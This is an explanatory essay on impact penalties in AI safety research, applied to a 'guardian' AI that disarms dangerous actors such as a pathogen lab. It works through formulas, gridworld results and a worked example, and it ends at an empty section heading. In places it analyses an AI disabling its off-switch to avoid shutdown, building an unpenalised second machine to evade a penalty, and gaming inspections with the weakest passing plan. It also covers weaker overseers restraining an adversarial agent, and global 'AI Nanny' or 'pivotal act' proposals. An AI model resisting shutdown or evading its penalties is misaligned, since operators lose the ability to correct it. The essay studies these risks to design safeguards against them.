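# Disarming dangerous actors under penalties that protect other agents' options

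## Impact penalties, other agents' options and the guardian's job

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI's reward in proportion to how much its action changes the world or what anyone can do in it. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The penalty is meant to keep a capable AI from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. It interferes only a little with most jobs, such as cleaning a floor, which a robot can do without breaking a vase.

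Suppose an AI's operators have told it to stop a small group from building a weapon, such as a pathogen, and the AI is also penalized for reducing what anyone can do. It can seize the group's equipment, freeze its accounts or destroy its stocks, but each of these works by leaving people unable to do something they could do before. That loss is the purpose of the task, whereas the broken vase was an accident in the course of cleaning the floor. A penalty large enough to keep the AI from restricting people in general will also discourage the one thing its operators want it to do, and a small penalty may still let it restrict people a good deal.

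A guardian AI has a limited mandate to prevent catastrophes, if necessary by stopping others. Its target is the actor whose dangerous capability it aims to remove, and a bystander is anyone else its action affects. An option here is a goal that a particular agent can reach, not a packaged skill, which the word can also mean in reinforcement learning. The designer wants targeted disarmament, in which the target loses the weapon but everyone, including the target, keeps as many other options as possible.

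### Why designers penalise impact

People who write objectives leave things out. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because no one thought to penalise this. A designer could add a rule against it, but the list of such rules would never be complete. An impact penalty replaces the list by penalising change in general.

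An impact penalty must also define what counts as change, because every action rearranges an enormous number of atoms and most of that rearranging doesn't matter. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) retell a thought experiment in which an AI notices that it has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. If the penalty measured displaced mass, killing every human being would count as a much smaller change than this. The penalties that matter for disarmament instead measure how much an action changes what an agent can still achieve.

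### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from the present state if it tried. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, built a penalty on it, attainable utility preservation (AUP). The designer supplies the reward for the task, $R$, and a set of auxiliary goals, each with a reward function of its own. When the agent is in state $s$ and considers action $a$, its reward becomes

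$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The attainable utility $Q_i(s,a)$ of auxiliary goal $i$ is the total discounted reward the agent could expect if it took action $a$ now and then pursued goal $i$ as well as it could. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Each difference in the upper sum measures how much easier or harder the action makes one auxiliary goal to achieve, compared with inaction. The bars take the absolute value, so gains and losses both add to the penalty. The lower sum is the agent's total attainable utility across the auxiliary goals if it does nothing this step, and dividing by it removes the arbitrary units of the auxiliary rewards. The parameter $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as the designer's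 belief about how badly specified $R$ might be.

In most of the test worlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can achieve nothing. Every auxiliary value drops to zero, so under this scaling the upper sum equals the lower one and the agent's net reward is $1 - \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the agent never reaches the goal.

In 2019, the auxiliary goals surprisingly turned out to work even when they were random. This is because different goals depend on the same means. An agent that wrecks a factory machine makes it harder to achieve every goal that needs the machine, including the one the designer should have specified. In small gridworlds (toy environments of a few cells), five random auxiliary goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020)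 extended the method to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules make patterns of cells grow and die, and showed that a single random auxiliary goal was enough there.

AUP as published uses a two-sided penalty, which applies to every change in attainable utility, gains as well as losses. The alternative is a losses-only penalty. Turner and colleagues penalized gains, even though nobody minds a robot becoming better at the right goal, because of the off-switch. Suppose the agent predicts that its operators will shut it down if it does nothing. Avoiding shutdown then increases what it can achieve on almost every goal, so a losses-only penalty would not penalize it for doing so. They tested this in five gridworlds, one of which contained an off-switch. AUP, with a planner that looked several steps ahead, got the best outcome in all five. A variant that penalized only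 losses got the best outcome in four and failed in the off-switch world.

Relative reachability is the best-known losses-only penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can get from one state of the world to another: 1 if it is already there, less the more steps it needs, 0 if it can never arrive. Their penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states,

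$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

where $R$ now stands for reachability, $s_t$ is the present state, $s'_t$ the state to compare it with, and the $\max$ throws away any gains. An older measure checked only whether the agent could return to the comparison state, so it gave the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. Averaging over all states fixes that. Krakovna and colleagues also face the case of harm that the task requires. An agent can cross a room without breaking the vase, but it cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, and their answer is to set the weight of the penalty so that the reward for the omelette outweighs the eggs while the small gain from a shortcut does not outweigh the vase. One could treat the weapon as an egg and give the guardian a very large reward for disarming the group. The guardian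 would still prefer the gentler of two equally reliable plans. But the larger the reward, the more damage to bystanders it would accept for a slightly surer success.

### The inaction baseline

Both penalties compare the world with a baseline. The world as it was when the agent started is a poor baseline when things other than the agent also cause changes. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating is irreversible, so an agent penalized for every departure from the starting state takes the dish off the belt. A guardian with that baseline would have a reason to keep the world as it was when the guardian was activated.

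The remedy is the inaction baseline, a forecast of what would happen if the AI did nothing. In that forecast the customer eats the sushi anyway, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting it happen. A problem remains if the forecast starts from the moment the agent was first switched on. Suppose a robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In the forecast the vase breaks, so every later moment with an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the robot has an incentive to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a guardian might disarm a group, take its reward and then let the group rearm. Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing acting now with not acting now at each step, so that the agent is penalized only once for each action. In the rest of this discussion, every loss and gain is measured against a forecast of inaction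 made when the guardian decides.

The size of the penalty depends heavily on how far ahead the forecast runs. In the off-switch case, with the discount rate that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1 if the comparison looks one step ahead, but would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore extend both forecasts through several steps of inaction and compare where they end. A weapon may sit unfinished for months, and if the guardian's forecast stops before the group would have used it, the forecast includes what the group loses by being disarmed but not the harm the weapon would have done.

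Inaction is not always a safe default either. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car about to enter a curve, which will crash if it does nothing. A guardian is in a similar position whenever there is a dangerous actor it needs to stop.

### Own options and other people's

The $Q$ terms in the AUP formula all belong to the acting agent. The formula compares what the AI could achieve with what it could otherwise have achieved, and does not include what anyone else could achieve. Turner says he hopes that an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will also keep its ability to pursue the correct one, and so will not do large damage by the standard of the correct goal. Other people are unharmed only if this hope holds. He adds that his methods do not reliably prevent an AI from seeking power.

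*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case in which preserving an agent's own attainable utility fails to preserve other agents' options. A tall robot puts an object on a high shelf. The robot can take it down again, so its own attainable utility hardly changes, but shorter agents can no longer reach the object. Similarly, a robot might keep the screwdriver after finishing a job, which if anything improves its own position but is bad for everyone else who needs one.

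The mismatch is worse for a guardian. If it wrecked a laboratory, or the power station next door, a penalty on its own abilities would be small unless some auxiliary goal happened to depend on the building. But it would incur the full penalty for becoming able to intervene at all, since access to the group's computers increases what it can do. A designer needs nearly the opposite. A penalty on gaining power restrains well-meaning and dangerous agents alike.

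Naiff and Goel call such measures indexical, meaning that they are tied to the agent doing the measuring. They note that an agent penalized for increasing its own ability can avoid the penalty by building a second machine, outside its control, to take the powerful actions. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (November 2026) distinguishes its method from AUP on the ground that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options.

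Later work measures other agents' options directly. Klassen and colleagues list goals together with the agents who might pursue them, then use a planning program to check which of those agents could still succeed after the AI has acted. This gives a score for the options lost. A goal together with one such agent is a goal-agent pair, the natural unit for counting the options that disarmament removes. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) deals with learning agents and adds a term to the AI's reward for the return that others can expect, which can be weighted differently for each of them. In one experiment, two agents each had to build a box, and there was one key to the factory. With no weight on the other's return, the first agent kept the key, scoring −24 and leaving the second with −123. Once the weight passed about one ninetieth, the first agent brought the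 key back, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the second agent's to −33. An agent that keeps the key can still do everything it could do before, so a penalty on its own lost options gives it no reason to bring the key back.

To measure others directly, the AI has to know or guess what other people might want and what they can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out where a realistic picture of this would come from. They also note that different agents' rewards may differ greatly in scale, which makes them hard to add up. AUP avoids both difficulties because it measures only the AI itself.

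Empowerment measures someone's freedom of action, without a list of goals, by how much their actions influence their future states. Turner and colleagues define it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its later observations, or how much you could learn about what the agent will see by knowing what it did. A prisoner in a locked cell has next to none, because tomorrow looks the same whatever he does. An early proposal was to avoid side effects by keeping the AI's own empowerment low. Later, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues recount, others built assistants that tried to raise a human's empowerment, and in some cases these helped more than assistants that tried to guess what the human wanted. Turner and colleagues object that the measure depends too much on how one encodes the actions. It also may not help a guardian's designer distinguish a person with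 a pathogen from a person with a printing press, since both may have a great deal of influence over what happens next.

The AUP line itself has also moved beyond the agent's own abilities. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, keep the shape of the penalty and replace the $Q$ terms with arbitrary scoring functions, which they call overseers. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a hand-written safety check, or anything else that gives each proposed action a number. The penalty adds up how far each score for the proposed action lies from the score for a cautious default action. And $\lambda$ is no longer a guess that the designer makes once. After every decision a controller adjusts it,

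$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm just observed, on a scale from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of violations that the operators will tolerate, and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. A violation pushes $\lambda$ up and clean steps let it drift down. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate then settles at or below $\alpha$, even if an adversary picks the situations. On a modified set of software-repair tasks, weaker overseers restrained a stronger agent that was deliberately working against them, and in MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text games that tracks unethical behaviour, violations fell substantially while the agent kept its reward.

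A designer could make one of the scores measure whether a bystander can still do what she could do before, so this is probably the most flexible framework now available. But it fits a guardian awkwardly. The proof requires that enough caution eventually removes the harm, which holds because a very large $\lambda$ makes the agent choose the default every time. A guardian's natural default is to stand by while the group finishes its weapon, so if the observed harm includes what the weapon does, no increase in $\lambda$ will bring the rate of harm down. The guarantee also applies to an average over many decisions, and a guardian may have to disarm a given group only once.

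### Two proposals for a guardian

The idea of a guardian is older than AUP. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a machine somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a massive robot force. It would keep things under control while humanity worked out how to reach a good Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds our own. He argues that nobody can halt technology, that it lets ever smaller groups do ever greater damage, and that governments are too slow to keep up. He also thinks a mildly superhuman caretaker would be much easier to build than a vastly superhuman AI that reliably shares our values.

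One of the AI Nanny's built-in goals is to stop anyone from developing a technology that could keep it from achieving the rest. Every company, laboratory and government therefore loses the option of building a smarter AI, or anything else that might challenge the Nanny, without its consent. Surveillance on that scale also takes away everyone's option of acting unobserved. Goertzel limits the Nanny by requiring it to cede control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, and by giving it a strong inhibition against doing what a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. The second limit is a crude impact rule that protects majorities but offers little to a bystander whose losses most people would not mind. The time limit is not essential to the idea, since his later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also allows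 for a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's version is the "pivotal act". In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that whoever first has an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that they can direct must use it to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one that destroys the world. He thinks restraint by the leader is not enough, because five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", the chips used to train AI systems. He says that he does not advocate this and means it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be. Taken literally, it would remove the ability to train advanced AI from the handful of projects that might do so dangerously, but nearly all of the people who lost something would be bystanders who use the chips for purposes such as games, film or weather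 forecasting.

*AGI Ruin* also contains an argument that counts against impact penalties in general. Yudkowsky holds that no "pivotal weak act" exists, because an AI weak enough to be safe for that reason could not stop every rival. If he is right, a penalty that caps the total size of the AI's effects would rule out the only acts worth building a guardian for, and the designer would need a penalty that distinguishes between effects. The argument has much less force against the small group and its pathogen. Shutting one laboratory has a far smaller effect than destroying the world's supply of chips, and a guardian with a moderate penalty might well manage it.

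Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online AI alignment reference, defines the term more broadly, as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Some of its examples, such as making humans much more intelligent, disarm nobody. Another is a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, in the nice case only temporarily and by means that cause "only acceptable amounts of collateral damage". This is the closest the early literature comes to targeted disarmament, though some people who work on AI risk think that even planning such an act does harm. The entry does not specify how much damage is acceptable, or to whom. A penalty on other agents' lost options would at least quantify the damage, provided it gives a sensible figure when the guardian removes a weapon and changes nothing else.

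## How the penalty scores an act of disarmament

The simplest way to quantify collateral damage is to count the goals that people can no longer reach. Klassen and colleagues define such a count, the goal side effect score, for a world that several agents share. One agent carries out a task, and then another has a turn. They compare this to roommates who cook separately in a shared kitchen, each starting with it as the last cook left it.

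The designer starts by listing a set $H$ of goal-agent pairs $(G,i)$, in which agent $i$ can reach goal $G$ at the outset, and gives each pair a weight $w(G,i)$. If the acting agent's plan $\pi$ leaves the world in state $s_\pi$, its score is

$$\text{score}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\,i \text{ cannot reach } G \text{ from } s_\pi\,\big]$$

The last factor is 1 if no sequence of agent $i$'s own actions leads from $s_\pi$ to $G$, and 0 otherwise. When every weight is 1, the score is the number of goals lost. Klassen and colleagues call a plan goal-preserving if it has the lowest score among the plans that complete the task.

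The score measures only whether goals remain reachable, so it doesn't change if a bridge closes and the town can still travel by a ten-hour detour. Klassen and colleagues mention that one could also count goals that become harder to reach. Because $H$ contains only goals that were reachable at the start, a plan gets no credit for making new goals reachable.

The weights can express probability, so that $w(G,i)$ is the chance that the next agent to act will be $i$ and will want $G$. A goal-preserving plan is then one that is most likely to leave that agent able to do what it wants. This is sensible for an agent working in a kitchen, but it gives a guardian the wrong incentive. A group determined to build a weapon is likely to pursue that goal, so the penalty for disarming would be highest for the most determined groups. The weights can instead express how much it matters that an agent stays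 free to pursue a goal, whether or not anybody expects it to. A designer who reads them this way can give the goal of building a weapon a low weight or exclude it.

### Tests in four small worlds

In the world Klassen and colleagues built for their experiments, a robot truck has to drive to a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals cannot enter an oily square. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route makes all three goals unreachable, for a score of 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right ones lowers the score to 1.

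In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues adapt the other three worlds from standard planning-competition problems, making each aircraft, robot or hoist a separate agent. In zenotravel, aircraft carry passengers. In floortile, robots paint patterns on a floor and cannot stand on painted tiles, so one robot can easily block another. In storage, hoists move crates from containers into depots.

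To find a goal-preserving plan, Klassen and colleagues translate the problem into a larger one that existing planning software can solve. The planner completes the task and saves a copy of the resulting world. It then tries to reach each listed goal from that copy, using only the relevant agent's actions, and restores the copy before the next attempt. Each goal left unreached adds its weight to the plan's penalty, so the plan with the lowest penalty is the one that interferes least with other agents' goals. They compared these plans with ordinary ones, which ignore side effects, and with plans that change as few facts about the world as possible.

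| Problem | Goal-agent pairs | Goals lost, ordinary plan | Goals lost, fewest-changes plan | Goals lost, goal-preserving plan | Planning time in seconds, ordinary and goal-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 and 38.0 |
| Zenotravel (three problems) | 2 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | up to 0.5 and up to 26.3 |
| Floortile-a | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 and 56.4 |
| Floortile-b | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 54.6 |
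| Floortile-c | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 and 97.2 |
| Storage-a and -b | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and up to 15.5 |
| Storage-c | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 16.2 |
| Storage-c, every object doubled | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 21.0 |
| Storage-c, every object tripled | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 and 53.7 |

Outside the wildlife world, the goal-preserving plans didn't make any goals unreachable for other agents. The fewest-changes plans were less reliable. They didn't help the beaver or the raccoon, and in one floortile problem the plan left another robot unable to reach a goal that it could still reach under the ordinary plan. An agent that disturbs less of the world doesn't necessarily leave others more able to act, so a guardian's designer has good reason to count other agents' options rather than, say, damaged machines.

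Otherwise the evidence is thin. Ordinary plans prevented other agents from reaching a goal in only five of the twelve problems, and two of those five are storage-c with irrelevant objects added. No problem had more than four pairs, whereas a real town has many more. The planning times also exclude translation, which rose from 0.9 to 48.5 seconds when Klassen and colleagues tripled the objects in storage-c, though they think a smarter translation would help. A more serious problem for disarmament is that the other agents do nothing while the first one acts, whereas a group that sees its equipment disappearing will react.

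Klassen and colleagues also warn that someone could reverse the method to restrict what others can do. They compare this to Stackelberg planning, in which a leader looks for actions that take little effort and make a follower's task as difficult as possible. A guardian needs both uses of the method, because it has to make one goal unreachable for one agent and should choose, among the plans that do so, the one that burdens everybody the least.

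### A laboratory, a hospital and a town

Suppose a group, X, runs a laboratory and can reach three goals: making a weapon, making a vaccine, and teaching. A nearby hospital can reach two: diagnostics and emergency care. A town can reach three: work, travel, and trade. That makes eight goal-agent pairs, each with a weight of 1. If nobody intervenes, X uses the weapon with probability $p$, which puts all five of the hospital's and town's goals out of reach but none of X's own. The guardian has three plans, each certain to end the threat.

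| Plan | X loses | Hospital loses | Town loses | Goals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove one synthesiser | weapon, vaccine | nothing | nothing | 2 |
| 2. Seize the laboratory | weapon, vaccine, teaching | diagnostics | nothing | 4 |
| 3. Cut the power grid | weapon, vaccine, teaching | diagnostics, emergency care | work, trade | 7 |

The goal side effect score, in the last column, ranks the plans correctly. But it doesn't help the guardian decide whether to act, because doing nothing scores 0 at any value of $p$. Klassen and colleagues use classical planning, which assumes that nothing happens unless the acting agent does it, so a planner of this kind can't represent an attack by X next month.

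To include the attack, the designer can replace "can or cannot reach" with a probability and compare each plan with the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give a general formula for penalties of this type, which for goal-agent pairs becomes

$$\text{penalty}(\pi) = \sum_{(G,i)\in H} w(G,i)\, f\big(V_{G,i}(\varnothing) - V_{G,i}(\pi)\big)$$

Here $V_{G,i}(\pi)$ is the probability that agent $i$ can reach $G$ if the guardian carries out the plan, and $V_{G,i}(\varnothing)$ is the same probability if the guardian does nothing. The function $f$ determines how gains and losses count. With $f(d) = |d|$, the penalty is two-sided, like AUP's. With $f(d) = \max(d, 0)$, it counts only losses, like relative reachability. With $f(d) = d$, it is a net penalty, in which gains cancel losses.

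If the guardian does nothing, each of X's goals has probability 1 and each bystander goal has probability $1-p$. Removing the synthesiser lowers the probabilities of the weapon and vaccine goals from 1 to 0, a total loss of 2. It also raises the probability of each of the five bystander goals from $1-p$ to 1, a total gain of $5p$. The two-sided penalty is therefore $2+5p$, the losses-only penalty is 2 and the net penalty is $2-5p$.

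Seizing the laboratory takes three goals from X. It also takes away the hospital's diagnostics, but the hospital had only a $1-p$ chance of keeping those, so the losses total $3 + (1-p) = 4-p$. The other four bystander goals gain $p$ each. Cutting the grid takes three goals from X and four from the bystanders, so the losses total $3 + 4(1-p) = 7-4p$. The only gain is $p$ for travel.

| Penalty | Plan 1: synthesiser | Plan 2: laboratory | Plan 3: power grid |
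|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | $2+5p$ | $4+3p$ | $7-3p$ |
| at $p=0.6$ | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| at $p=0.9$ | 6.5 | 6.7 | 4.3 |
| Losses-only | $2$ | $4-p$ | $7-4p$ |
| at $p=0.6$ | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| at $p=0.9$ | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Net | $2-5p$ | $4-5p$ | $7-5p$ |
| at $p=0.6$ | −1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| at $p=0.9$ | −2.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

The two-sided penalty fails badly here because it counts all the good done by removing the synthesiser as impact, and that good increases with the danger X poses. The penalty for cutting the grid falls as $p$ rises. Above $p = 0.625$ it is the lowest of the three, so a guardian that had to stop X would black out the town to keep its impact low.

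A two-sided penalty measures distance from the forecast, which in this case is a disaster. Saving a single bystander goal moves its probability from $1-p$ to 1, which adds $p$ to the penalty. Destroying it moves the probability from $1-p$ to 0, which adds $1-p$. Destroying the goal therefore adds less when $p$ is above one half. Cutting the grid destroys four bystander goals that would survive if the synthesiser were removed instead, which lowers the penalty by $4(2p-1)$ compared with removing the synthesiser. It also takes away X's teaching, which adds 1. Cutting the grid therefore has the lower total penalty when $p > 0.625$.

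The losses-only penalty always ranks the three plans correctly, but the gaps shrink as the threat grows. At $p = 0.9$, cutting the grid takes three more goals from bystanders than seizing the laboratory, but its penalty is only 0.3 higher. The bystanders would probably have lost those goals anyway, so taking them adds little to the guardian's penalty. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, an AI driving a car that would otherwise crash incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in it.

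Under the net penalty, the gaps stay at 2 and 3 for every value of $p$. Losses minus gains equals the total before the plan minus the total after it, and the total before is the same for every plan. The net penalty therefore ranks the plans exactly as the simple count of lost goals does. The value of $p$ matters only in the comparison with doing nothing, where removing the synthesiser scores below zero once $p$ is above 0.4.

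### The reason for penalising gains

When Turner and colleagues chose to penalise gains, they were thinking of an AI that might disable its off-switch. Suppose an AI expects its operators to switch it off with probability 0.95, but could reach each of its goals if left on. Disabling the switch then adds 0.95 per goal to a two-sided penalty, which counts both gains and losses, and adds nothing to a losses-only penalty.

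This is the same arithmetic as saving the hospital from an attack with a probability of 0.95, and the formula does not distinguish between an AI that escapes its operators and a hospital that escapes a pathogen.

Krakovna and colleagues also tested agents in a world with an off-switch. Under an inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while those penalised for all differences did not. This result depends on the set-up. Every version left the switch alone when the baseline was the starting state, and the pattern didn't hold in another test world, where an interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. Krakovna and colleagues concede that penalising all differences can impede desirable change more than penalising losses does. Saving five goals from a weapon is a highly desirable change, so this concern applies to disarmament.

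The remedy looks fairly simple once the designer labels each goal on the list with the agent it belongs to. The off-switch argument is about the guardian's own gains, so the designer can put a two-sided penalty on the guardian's goals and a losses-only or net penalty on everyone else's. AUP could not make this distinction because all of its auxiliary goals belonged to the AI. Under a net penalty, a guardian that expects to save many people might still disable its off-switch to do so, because the credit for saving them could outweigh the penalty on its own gains. The guardian's own goals would need heavy weights to prevent this.

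### What the lost weapon adds

Every plan in the example takes X's weapon from probability 1 to 0, so the weapon adds exactly 1 to all nine formulas in the table. Without that 1, the two-sided penalties would be $1+5p$, $3+3p$ and $6-3p$, and the gaps between the plans and the threshold of 0.625 would stay the same. The same holds for any other weight on the weapon. As long as all the plans succeed, counting the lost weapon as harm cannot change which plan the guardian chooses.

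Counting the weapon among X's options can change whether the guardian acts, because doing nothing leaves X with the weapon and so avoids that part of the penalty. Suppose that ending the threat earns a reward of 1.5, and that the guardian subtracts a losses-only penalty at its full value. Removing the synthesiser then yields $1.5 - 2 = -0.5$, while doing nothing yields 0, so the guardian does not act. If the penalty did not count the weapon as a lost option, removing the synthesiser would yield 0.5 and the guardian would act.

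A designer can avoid this by making the guardian consider its task before side effects. Klassen and colleagues do this with goal-preserving plans, comparing only plans that complete the task, which rules out doing nothing. Saisubramanian and colleagues, whose method *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* describes, also put the assigned task first, then minimize side effects within a set allowance for worse performance. A guardian built this way would never refrain from acting because X would lose a weapon, but it would cut the grid if no other plan worked.

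The Mother-Child paper reverses the order by putting a limit on harm to others first. The AI then pursues its own objective only among the plans that stay within that limit. This would stop the guardian from cutting the grid. But if the limit also protects X and the weapon counts as a loss, setting the limit below 2 rules out all three plans. A limit that covers only the hospital and the town would avoid this problem.

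A plan may also disarm X only partly. Suppose a weaker version of plan 1 removes a component that X may be able to replace. X keeps a chance $q$ of making the weapon and the vaccine, and the probability of an attack falls to $pq$. Every loss and gain is then multiplied by $1-q$. At $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the losses-only penalty is 1, compared with 2 for the full plan, and the two-sided penalty is 3.25, compared with 6.5. Both penalties are lower for the weaker version, although it leaves the town with a 45% chance of attack. The net penalty is lower for the full version, at −2.5 against −1.25.

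The guardian's choice then depends on how its operators reward it. If the reward for the task also shrinks by $1-q$, reward and penalty stay in proportion, and the guardian still chooses between disarming X completely and leaving X alone. If the operators give the full reward for any plan that passes an inspection, a guardian with a losses-only penalty does best with the weakest plan that passes. The original yes-or-no score has a cruder version of this problem. A plan that only delayed the weapon by ten years would add nothing to the score, because X could still make the weapon eventually.

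### Can an impartial penalty be useful?

When Turner presented AUP on an online forum in 2018, he considered measuring impact by what humanity could attain, but decided against it because it would be complicated and the AI's own attainable utility seemed to work better as a stand-in. Rohin Shah, an AGI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied that penalising changes in what humans can attain would be a bad idea anyway, since the AI would never help us do anything. He expected AUP to have the same problem to the extent that the AI's abilities track ours. He also found it strange to penalise increases as well as decreases.

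Removing the synthesiser is a clear case of what he meant, because the $5p$ in its two-sided penalty of $2+5p$ is entirely a penalty for helping.

Shah also made a more general claim, that an impact measure probably cannot be objective, safe and useful all at once. In his terms, an objective measure does not depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one still lets the AI do things people want. To show that being objective and safe is not enough, he imagined an AI that can get a reward of at most 1 and receives a penalty of 2 for everything except doing nothing. The AI would never act, yet this penalty would meet nearly all of Turner's criteria for a good impact measure. Shah said that he had not proved the claim, but that anyone proposing an impact measure should explain why the claim is false for theirs.

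Turner answered that such sweeping claims had often made the problem look harder than it was, and that Shah had overlooked human approval. A switched-off AI can't achieve anything, so any action that makes people more likely to switch it off changes its attainable utility for every goal at once and incurs a large penalty. If people shut the AI down when they dislike what it does, it has a reason to avoid such actions without anyone having to program human values into it. Turner acknowledged that the AI could still do small, bad things if it were practically certain that nobody would find out.

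Shah liked the idea but thought it captured only part of what was missing. He pointed out that if an asteroid were about to wipe us out, the AI could not stop it, even though it would know we wanted it stopped. He also thought that the more the measure relied on approval, the less objective it would be, until it was effectively a method for learning human values. Turner agreed that AUP was too strict in some respects, but saw no reason to think nobody could loosen it.

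The guardian's situation is close to the asteroid case, and approval only partly helps. Suppose the operators would certainly switch the guardian off for cutting the grid (plan 3) and would leave it running otherwise. If the list includes some of the guardian's own goals, each with a weight of 1, each adds 1 to the penalty for cutting the grid. At $p = 0.9$ the two-sided penalty for cutting the grid is 2.2 lower than for removing the synthesiser, so three such goals would make removing the synthesiser the better choice. But approval doesn't reduce the penalty of 6.5 for removing the synthesiser, and doing nothing still scores 0. Approval could even raise the penalty for acting. If the operators would switch off a guardian that did nothing, acting would save it from shutdown, and a two-sided penalty counts that gain too.

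A guardian's designer therefore has to give up something on Shah's list, and objectivity seems the best candidate. Treating a lost weapon differently from a lost vaccine is a value judgement, but nearly everyone outside X would share it, so the designer can probably write it down without solving the general problem of teaching an AI what people want.

A commenter in the same forum discussions said that people will want AI systems to help design and enforce agreements that avoid risks from technology, to negotiate, and to improve institutions. The commenter expected things to go wrong gradually, as AI made the world more complex and people lost the ability to steer it, and did not see why the bad outcomes would involve more measurable impact than the good ones. Enforcing an agreement on dangerous technology often means taking away somebody's ability to build it, so a penalty that forbids large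 effects could prevent an AI from enforcing the agreement while doing little to stop this gradual loss of control.

Turner replied that limiting how far each AI could push the world would slow the whole process down, which would itself help. The commenter agreed that low impact is the right thing to ask for in one situation, when people can already build an AI that would transform the world, have agreed not to, and mainly fear doing it by accident. An AI that enforced such an agreement would still need permission to have a large effect on anyone who broke it.

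## Choosing which options to protect

The simplest way to let a guardian disarm X is to stop protecting the option of making the weapon. The designer gives the goal of making the weapon a weight of 0, for X and for anyone else who can reach it, and leaves every other goal at 1. In the laboratory example, this lowers each losses-only penalty by 1.

| Plan | Weapon counted | Weapon left out | Left out, at $p=0.9$ | Losses that still count |
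|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove one synthesiser | $2$ | $1$ | 1.0 | X's vaccine |
| 2. Seize the laboratory | $4-p$ | $3-p$ | 2.1 | X's vaccine and teaching, the hospital's diagnostics |
| 3. Cut the power grid | $7-4p$ | $6-4p$ | 2.4 | X's vaccine and teaching, four goals of the hospital and the town |

Leaving the weapon out keeps the plans in the same order but makes the penalty easier to tune. Suppose again that ending the threat earns a reward of 1.5, and that the designer multiplies the penalty by $\lambda$. A good $\lambda$ is low enough that the guardian removes the synthesiser, and high enough that the guardian would do nothing rather than cut the grid if no gentler plan existed. At $p = 0.9$, $\lambda$ has to lie between 0.44 and 0.75 if the weapon is counted, and between about 0.63 and 1.5 if it is left out.

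A wider range helps because designers usually find $\lambda$ by trial and error. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) say designers typically start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does its job. They warn that lowering it in fixed steps can skip the useful range, so that the agent goes from doing nothing to doing damage.

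"Anyone else" should not include the guardian. If the weapon has no weight for the guardian either, the guardian can confiscate X's pathogen and keep it without being penalized for becoming armed. The weapon therefore has to stay on the list of the guardian's own goals, where the penalty counts gains as well as losses.

### The lost vaccine

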